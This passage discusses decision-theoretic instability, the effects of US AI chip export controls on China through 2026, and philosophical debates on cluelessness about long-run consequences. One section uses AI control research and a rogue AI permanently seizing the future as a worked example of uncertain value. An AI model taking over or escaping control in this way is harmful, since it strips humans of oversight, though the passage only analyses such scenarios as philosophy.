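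James Joyce, another philosopher, reaches the same point from a principle about evidence. The principle, quoted in the forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, is that people should act on their estimates only if these take account of all the freely available relevant evidence. The man's leaning towards Aleppo is free evidence about the book, so he should keep taking account of it until his credence stops changing. The options are then tied, and he can pick either. The post's objection is that an extra step with no causal consequences can change what Joyce's theory recommends.

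Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary. On this view, causal decision theory gives the right answer for whatever the person believes at the time, and the answer may change when those beliefs change. Thinking takes time, so it can be rational to act before reaching equilibrium. Joyce would agree when further thought has serious enough drawbacks.

Armendt uses the point to answer an objection from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. At first she thinks she is unlikely to shoot and so probably has no lesion, which makes shooting look best. Egan considers this irrational because someone who decides to shoot should expect to miss. Armendt replies that Egan has taken one more step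 and stopped. If Mary decides not to shoot, she has reason to think she has no lesion, and shooting looks best again. The intuition that she should refrain depends on stopping at an arbitrary step.

The three views lead to much the same practical advice. Finding an exact equilibrium can be very difficult when there are many options or unequal payoffs. But someone who recognizes that their reasoning is cycling this way knows it would end in a tie. Armendt therefore suggests that they rule out any options that would still be worse at equilibrium, then "just pick" from the rest.

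It is less clear what it means to be at the equilibrium. With a credence of 0.5, the man still has no plan, and once he decides on a city, the other looks better again. Schwarz discusses whether being undecided just means having such credences or is a state that some chance process must resolve, and is unsure what the man should do. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls the right response to this kind of instability an open problem.

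Suppose the man can pay a small sum to let a coin toss choose the city, and Death can't predict the toss. *Dicing with death* argues that the only equilibrium is for him to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. He already thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city, so he sees no benefit in the toss. But an onlooker who knows Death's record would tell him to pay, because only 10% of people who choose by deliberating survive, compared with half of those who toss the coin. More deliberation would not improve his chances, because Death's predictions are just as reliable however many steps the man takes.

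## Chip export controls as a chain of expected responses

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. People who argue about this policy often try to predict several successive responses to it.

1. Without advanced chips, China's AI developers make slower progress. Deny them the chips.
2. Denial leads Chinese companies to build their own chips and to get more out of the ones they have. Sell.
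3. Sales also keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology. Sell.
4. Every chip sold adds to China's computing power. Deny.
5. The Chinese government may refuse the chips to protect its own industry, and then permission to sell changes little.

Most people on both sides of the export control debate assume that a larger American lead in AI is good, but they disagree about which policy produces one. Responses to a real policy take time and may undo only part of its effect, whereas in matching pennies each best response completely undoes the one before. Researchers have measured several of the responses to export controls.

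### From the first ban to the H20

The first rule dates from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion before April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for them.

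The government reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

A broader rule was abandoned even sooner. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

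### The H200 and remote access

On December 8, 2025, the administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples before export.

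Few chips arrived at first. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government began to allow some imports in August, but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

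On November 16, 2026, the US government extended its chip export controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the new rule, a data center anywhere in the world needs a license for advanced American chips if it provides companies headquartered in China with more computing than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

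The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures against the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Has denial slowed Chinese AI?

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and finds that it has fallen over time.

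The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *US vs China*, an online collection of statistics, cites Stanford University's AI Index as putting the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with a range of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Critics can fairly cite this as a sign that the controls have not held China back much. But scores also converge when the best models approach the maximum score on a test, and the two sets of figures may come from different tests.

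Chinese developers have also had more chips than the controls allow. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The gap may therefore be narrow because the controls did not fully keep chips out, not because chips are unimportant. One direct sign that chips matter is a delay at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek finished a model late because it tried to train on Huawei's chips. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

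### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling was the quickest response. In *Written Testimony*, Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Early 2024 was more than a year after the first rule and only months after the second.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

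The share of the denied chips that smuggling replaced depends on how many China would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and its own factories. If it would otherwise have had 3 million, the controls denied it 1.8 million, and smuggling replaced 37% of those by Epoch AI's central estimate, or 89% at the top of its range. If it would have had 4 million, the central estimate falls to 24%.

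Renting is harder to measure and may be larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents abroad. At the top of that range, renting would more than offset the computing power denied in the example. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, argued that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. But the US government can try to cut off rented computing, unlike chips already in China, and the November rule does so.

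### A domestic industry

The second rung's prediction was right about the direction of change. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. The controls did not cause all of this growth, since demand for AI chips also rose sharply elsewhere. Nvidia more than doubled its data center revenue in the year to October 2026.

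The response is still small compared with what the controls withhold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It rates Huawei's best chip as about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. This is partly because other US controls limit what Huawei needs to expand production, so US policy both encourages a domestic industry and slows it down.

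TechCentral reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says there is "no need to worry" about the restrictions because Huawei can match its rivals by linking many chips together. Linking chips can make up for each chip being weaker, but it doesn't solve the problem of having too few chips. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

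Chinese companies have also become more efficient at using their chips. SemiAnalysis cites methods such as processing many requests together and splitting the work of running a model among different machines. But these methods narrow the gap less if American companies, which have far more chips, use them too.

### What sales would change

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. The case for his view is that customers who build their software around Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, while customers who can't buy them give Huawei revenue, experience and a reason to improve. Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

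But Nvidia's sales weaken Huawei only if they take customers away from it. While a memory shortage limits its output, Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Huang's argument will be stronger once the shortage ends. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that it will end soon. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

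The extra computing power from sales would arrive much sooner. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. They would increase China's total by about a third on Epoch AI's figures, or by about a fifth if the total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates.

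Most of this did not happen, because the Chinese government refused the chips. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, only about 2% of its data center revenue. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Its refusal reduces both the dependence that Huang hoped for and the extra computing power that McGuire feared.

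It also weakens the second rung. If the Chinese government promotes domestic chips whether or not the United States sells its own, most of that effort is not a response to the controls and is no reason to lift them. But the effort may still depend partly on US sales, since Chinese officials allowed some H200 imports and might have allowed more if Huawei had been further behind.

### Evidence, aims and bargaining

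A policy change is a rung on a deliberation ladder only if it happened because somebody learned or realized something about the policy's effects. Many of the changes in 2025 and 2026 had other causes. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to restart China's shipments of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. If so, the government gave up the H20 ban in exchange for rare earths, and the ban may have been working. The worldwide licensing system lapsed after a change of administration, though officials may also have learned something about its drawbacks from the protests.

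The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The rule's stated aim is American leadership in AI, but its official explanation includes no new estimate of Chinese chip production or smuggling. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The remote-access rule is closest to a change based on evidence. The goal of denying China computing power stayed the same, and the government closed a route that Chinese companies were using to get it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives this as the purpose. Even so, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.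 Huang had resigned days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Size and delay

| Response | Size | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Over a year after the first rule |
| Renting abroad | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | Unknown |
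| Chinese chip production | Under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Huawei still years behind in 2030 |
| Refusal of American chips | About 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong | Months |

Let B be the benefit to the United States if the controls met no response, f the fraction of it that responses cancel, and C the cost of the controls, such as lost sales and retaliation. Then

net benefit = B × (1 − f) − C

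If f is 0.4, China still has less computing power than it would without the controls, so its response shrinks the benefit but does not reverse it. Only an f above 1 would leave China with more. Someone who says "but they will build their own" therefore also has to say how much China will build, and when, to give a reason to lift the controls.

Even a partial response can make the controls not worthwhile if they are costly. When C is 30% of B, the controls are worthwhile only if f is below 0.7. The cost may be substantial. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Kress expects demand from other customers to make up for it.

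Delay matters even if the response eventually outweighs the original effect. Suppose the controls have their full effect for T years, after which the response cancels f times that effect each year, with f above 1. Ignoring costs, the early gains last until

T × f ÷ (f − 1)

years after the controls began. If f is 1.5 and the response takes one year, the gains are gone after three years. If it takes eight years, from 2022 to 2030, they last until 2046.

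This calculation gives every year equal weight. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2030 should care much more about the early gains, and someone who expects them in the 2040s should care more about the industry China will have by then. So two people can agree on how China will respond, how strongly and how soon, and still disagree about the controls because they expect powerful AI at different times.

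## Whether some signs can never be settled by thinking

The disputes about hardware, growth and chip controls all depend on quantities that better evidence would help people estimate. But some philosophers think our evidence may not support even a rough judgment about whether actions with very long-run effects do more good than harm, a predicament they call cluelessness. If they are right, someone could keep climbing a deliberation ladder forever and get no closer to knowing the sign.

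### Simple and complex cluelessness

Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. That child will do different things and affect who else is born. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such effects don't fade or cancel out. If there are 10,000 of them, equal in size and random in direction, the net effect is on average about 80 times the size of a single one, for better or worse. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman leads to a better history than walking past.

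Greaves still thinks people can ignore these effects when they decide. For every story in which helping leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The two stories cancel out in the comparison of expected value, so the benefit to the woman determines which choice is better. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Philip Trammell gives the example of a couple deciding whether to conceive a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday.

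James Lenman rejects the step from equal evidence to equal credence because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose we know only that each book on a shelf has a cover of a single color. Our credence that the next book is red could be 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, or 1/10 if we divide them into ten colors. Greaves replies that this shows only that the rule has exceptions, and that without some version of it nobody could draw conclusions from a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

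Cluelessness is complex when there are some reasons to think an action's long-run effects tend to be good, others to think they tend to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is paying for malaria nets. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding may also make citizens less likely to demand healthcare from their own governments. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not mirror images of the arguments that it is underpopulated, so symmetry gives no reason to weight them equally.

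Greaves is not sure how deep the problem goes. Everyday decisions often have the same structure, and few people find them troubling.

### Values that straddle zero

One way to describe complex cluelessness is to replace a single credence with a set of them. Suppose a policy is worth +10 if it does good and −10 if it does harm, and the evidence is compatible with any credence from 0.2 to 0.6 that it does good. Its expected value then ranges from −6 to +2. On this view, the evidence doesn't favor any credence in that range over the others, so more careful thought wouldn't identify a correct one.

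Adding a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 to the policy moves the interval only to between −5.5 and +2.5, which still includes both signs. If the policy's expected value had been exactly zero, the same benefit would have made it worth adopting. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. An open letter supporting a pause has about 34,000 signatures, and the number rises to 40,000. The increase is slightly better evidence for a pause, but DiGiovanni thinks it would be odd if it settled the question.

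The deadlock is therefore different from a tie, and treating it as one leads to contradictions. Suppose someone can't compare giving either $100 or $200 to charity A with giving $100 to charity B. If both comparisons were ties, giving $100 to A would be as good as giving $200 to A. Yet the person may be sure that the larger gift does more good.

Overlapping intervals don't always produce a deadlock, so the options have to be compared one credence at a time. The intervals for the policies with and without the bonus overlap, but the policy with the bonus is better at every credence in the set.

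Greaves considers what a person may do in a deadlock. A lenient rule permits any action unless another is better at every credence in the set, so it permits both adopting the policy and rejecting it. A strict rule permits an action only if no other is better at any credence, so it forbids both. A third rule makes it indeterminate whether either is permissible, which fits the discomfort people feel. Greaves also takes seriously the possibility that a rational person settles on one credence, in which case these decisions are not special.

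Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, observes that many people don't see why imprecise credences would matter, and sketches a formal treatment of cluelessness without them. Trammell stresses that being clueless differs from facing a wide range of possible values. A gambler who stakes a fortune on a fair coin faces an enormous range but knows exactly what the bet is worth, whereas a clueless person has no idea what to do. Trammell aims only to persuade readers that this predicament is real and that standard decision theory can't handle it, not to describe it in full.

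### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues that complex cluelessness affects every choice made for the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times. His argument starts from unawareness. People haven't thought of some outcomes at all and think of others only in broad terms. "AI takes over", for example, covers a vast number of futures, some much worse than others. The argument has three premises.

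1. **Normative.** To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb.
2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. An exact figure would then be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which action is better.
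3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

The conclusion is that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. People can still have other reasons to be honest or to help someone in front of them, so it doesn't follow that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni illustrates the third premise with AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. In one of his scenarios, this research lowers the chance that a rogue AI permanently determines the future by two percentage points. When the research prevents that outcome, benevolent people determine the future instead in 50% of cases, malevolent people do in 5%, and something else happens in the remaining 45%. On an arbitrary scale, the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the malevolent people's is worth −0.2, and the "something else"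 is worth zero. The research then raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058 if the benevolent people's future is worth 2, but lowers it by 0.0122 if that future is worth only 0.2.

The sign becomes negative whenever a future run by benevolent people is worth less than 1.42, about twice as much as one run by a rogue AI, because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to the benevolent future. The result therefore doesn't depend on the benevolent future being worth less than a third of the rogue one, which seems strange. The value of 0.7 for the rogue AI's future matters more, because the research does good in both versions for someone who thinks that future would be worthless. DiGiovanni calls his numbers wild guesses, and his argument requires only that nobody can justify excluding them.

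People justify excluding strange possibilities in ordinary life. For example, they don't usually refuse a sandwich because some unknown mechanism might make it deadly. DiGiovanni considers this reasonable because we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. We lack both that understanding and that record for civilizations that spread through space. We also tend to notice possibilities that interest us or our friends, so the ones we know about may not be typical of the rest.

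### The induction from past sign flips

DiGiovanni also supports the third premise with his pessimistic induction from past reversals. One of his examples is faster technological progress, which has historically been good for people but may now do harm by bringing advanced AI sooner. Another is the early warnings about AI, which drew people into building it and may also have done harm by adding descriptions of misbehaving AI to the text that models learn from.

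Ben West objected that people had merely misjudged known risks. He also asked for a clear case in which someone was confident of one sign and then, after learning something, became confident of the other. He guessed that most people who gave the early warnings had always thought doing so might cause harm. DiGiovanni offered the campaigns against beef as an example, but thought West was asking for too much. He argued that if a consideration changes a very uncertain positive estimate into a very uncertain negative one, the original verdict wasn't robust.

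That is true, but such a reversal is weak evidence for indeterminacy. As the random-walk model shows, someone with a precise estimate slightly above zero should also expect the estimate to change sign often. Reversals between two confident verdicts would be better evidence that people underestimate what they are missing, and DiGiovanni's only clear example of one is the beef campaigns.

### Fragile credences

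Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, keeps precise credences and asks how much they would change with further thought. No amount of thought will reveal how a short delay on a road affects births centuries later, so people can stop thinking about it. But Lewis's credence that economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future is fragile. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would change his central estimate but leave him only a little less uncertain. Because so much depends on the answer, he thinks the question deserves more study than how many children malaria nets save.

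In the forum discussion of *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, one commenter objects that studying the side effects of nets would be a strange way to spend the time. If growth turned out to matter most, the commenter argues, nets would almost certainly not be the best way to promote it, so people should look for the best way instead. This is a good objection to studying nets in particular, but it doesn't show that Lewis is wrong about credences.

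Questions that are neither symmetric nor tractable, such as how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a human's, are a bigger difficulty for his view. Someone may doubt that research will ever answer this question and still not think that the arguments on each side balance. A defender of precise credences can reply that we should choose a number anyway and act on it. That is consistent, but then fragility doesn't explain every complex case, and two people with the same evidence can choose different numbers and reach opposite verdicts.

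### Cancelling out

Another response is that if we have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, they should cancel out in expectation, even though they may be enormous, so we can decide based on the known effects.

One critic of DiGiovanni compares this to guessing which of two hidden piles of weights is heavier. The person who made them is right-handed, which might favor the right pile, but reads from left to right, which might favor the left. The piles probably aren't equal, yet it seems reasonable to expect no difference on average. If the wind blew a little dust from one pile onto the other, it would be reasonable to bet that the pile that gained dust is heavier.

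This is convincing for the piles, but they are close to a simple case. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" would change very little, and Greaves already accepts that unknown effects cancel in such cases. The arguments about population size don't have this symmetry.

DiGiovanni adds that people keep learning about what they have missed. Someone who discovers a new way for a project to backfire should probably change their view of the dangers they haven't yet discovered. A critic commenting on DiGiovanni's forum summary, *Cluelessness*, answered that this would solve the problem, because people could correct their estimates in the direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni replied that discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous, which is "fundamentally different from 'no update'".

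The reply rules out assuming that the unknown effects balance, but it doesn't show that nobody can estimate the correction. If nine of the last ten discoveries about a kind of project were unfavorable, most people would expect the next to be unfavorable too. DiGiovanni has to argue that the record is too biased or too unlike the future to support even that prediction.

### Slightly better than chance

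Lewis also argues that intuitions about long-run effects, like a voter's choice of candidate, only have to be slightly better than chance to be useful. If judging the sign correctly gains G and judging it wrongly loses G, being right 51% of the time gains 0.02G on average.

DiGiovanni doubts that we know even this much. A person's intuition may reflect the truth, or it may reflect what they find interesting and what their friends believe. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 45% to 60% accuracy, the judgment is worth between −0.1G and +0.2G, so its value could again be positive or negative.

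The best evidence against DiGiovanni is that some people make precise and successful predictions about wars and elections without listing every way events could unfold. He accepts that this is impressive but thinks it shows little about worlds transformed by AI or about space colonization. His critics answer that forecasters have no direct evidence about next year either. They argue that every prediction extrapolates from past events to a different situation, and that predicting the far future is a more extreme example.

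DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. His argument requires only that the range of reasonable estimates become wide enough to include both positive and negative values. But he concedes that we can't formally measure how wide the range is. His third premise also covers every pair of actions, and it is much easier to believe that we are clueless about some choices than about all of them.

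*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical skepticism about the external world. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a determined doubter, they would have almost no beliefs left. The comparison is a fair reply to a demand for proof, but DiGiovanni asks only that the reasons on one side be stronger, on balance, than the reasons on the other.

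### The competition of critiques

EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 17 to 23, 2026) included an essay competition for replies to DiGiovanni. According to *Results*, the competition received 76 entries. The judges withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 and wrote that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence of whether the replies succeed.

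*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* argues that some preferences are justified even if credences are imprecise. Suppose the credence that a technology does good can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Funding it is worth +10 if it does good and −10 if it does harm, and opposing it is worth the reverse. A compromise is worth −1 either way. Funding is worth −6 at a credence of 0.2, and opposing is worth −6 at 0.8, so neither is better than the compromise at every credence. But tossing a coin to choose between funding and opposing is worth 0 at every credence, so it is always better than the compromise.

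This is an exception to the claim that impartial altruism never favors one action over another. The essay recommends excluding actions that are not best at any credence in the set, and choosing one that is uniquely best at some credence. One judge replied that being best at a single credence is very weak support, since the same action may be terrible at another. For example, continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI company could be best on some assumptions and disastrous on others. The coin toss also gives the person no better reason to fund than they had before. Once it lands on "fund", they still have to choose between funding, worth anything from −6 to +6, and a compromise worth −1.

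An essay by Magnus Vinding, which shared second place, objects that the usual rule for comparing intervals is too abrupt. If an action's value lies between 0.1 and 10.2, the rule favors it over doing nothing. If the value lies between −0.1 and 10, the rule gives no verdict, though hardly anything has changed. Vinding proposes degrees of preference, such as

score = difference between the midpoints ÷ sum of the half-widths

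Doing nothing has a midpoint of zero and a half-width of zero, so the two actions score 1.02 and 0.98. DiGiovanni's argument would then leave many actions with strong but incomplete support. One judge objected that the ends of such intervals are hopelessly vague, which makes the score vague too. This is a serious problem for very wide intervals, where small changes at either end can move the midpoint across zero. But the usual rule depends on the same vague ends, and a slight change in one of them can completely change its result.

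Another winning essay defends a version of bracketing, which bases decisions on the effects we are not clueless about. In this version, we judge whether an action is better or worse for each person, and set aside people for whom we can't tell. A net is clearly good for the child who sleeps under it, so bracketing could justify buying one. Accepting bracketing means rejecting the first premise, because we no longer need to judge the total. DiGiovanni wrote that the essay made him more favorable to this version. He doubts that it will guide many decisions, because nets also seem to help some people in the far future and harm others.

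### What the two views predict about ladders

If the sign of an action is merely uncertain, informative arguments should on average make a consistent reasoner less uncertain. A single argument can increase uncertainty, but on average the amount beliefs move equals the amount uncertainty falls. If Lewis is right about fragile credences, uncertainty may fall very slowly.

If the sign is indeterminate, a new fact can leave people worse off. Suppose a policy is equally likely to increase or decrease the number of wild insects, and nothing else about it matters. An increase is good if insects' lives are worth living, and a decrease is good if they aren't. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that insects' lives are worth living starts with a credence of exactly 0.5 that the policy does good. If they learn that the policy increases the number of insects, that credence rises to 0.6, and their uncertainty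 falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

Someone whose credence about insects' lives covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9 also starts with a credence of exactly 0.5 that the policy does good, because the two possible effects balance whatever the lives are like. Learning the same fact, which is a correct and relevant rung, widens that credence to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Statisticians call this dilation.

More arguments can also narrow an imprecise credence. If it starts between 0.1 and 0.9, and ten arguments each double the odds that an action does good, the whole range ends above 0.99. This works only if people know how strong the arguments are. If each argument might double the odds or halve them, even a credence that started at 0.5 widens to a range from 0.03 to 0.97 after five arguments. The two views therefore differ most about arguments whose direction and strength are uncertain.

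### Whether any observation could tell them apart

People's behavior can't settle the question. Someone who stays undecided after a small improvement to one option seems to have imprecise credences, but a critic of DiGiovanni explains indecision about the open letter differently. While he thinks about a pause, each new thought moves his credence by more than 6,000 signatures would, so he wavers both before and after the signatures are added. Even if people do have imprecise credences, that wouldn't show whether they should.

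A long ladder may fail to narrow because the sign is indeterminate, because the remaining considerations are large, or because the reasoner overreacts to each one, so the failure doesn't show that thinking can never settle the sign. A ladder that does narrow is only slightly more informative, because people can become confident by ignoring what they don't know.

A simulation can show what each policy would achieve in a world with known rules. *The learning trap*, another competition entry, compares a precise Bayesian with agents that have imprecise credences, including one that keeps to the status quo when it can't compare its options. But whoever writes a simulation must decide which worlds are possible and how often each occurs. DiGiovanni's general reply to claims that precise credences work better is that these claims assume a precise distribution from the start.

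A record of real decisions would be better evidence. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where surprising considerations turn up at different rates, to see which methods still work as the rate increases. If judgments about the sign of large interventions were right in 60 of 100 cases that people can now evaluate, random guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time. That would weaken the third premise for decisions resembling those 100. If accuracy fell to 50% as surprises became more common, the premise would look stronger.

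No such test can measure the impartial value of an action, because nobody will observe the action's total effect on the future. Evidence can change how far people are willing to extrapolate from a forecasting record, but the other two premises concern what counts as a good reason, and no forecasting record is direct evidence for or against them.

The disagreement still affects whether people should keep deliberating. For someone with precise credences, the formula for one more rung never gives a negative value, so further thought is worthwhile unless it takes too much time or other resources. On DiGiovanni's view, research is an action with unknown long-run effects, and impartial altruism gives no more reason to do it than to stop.
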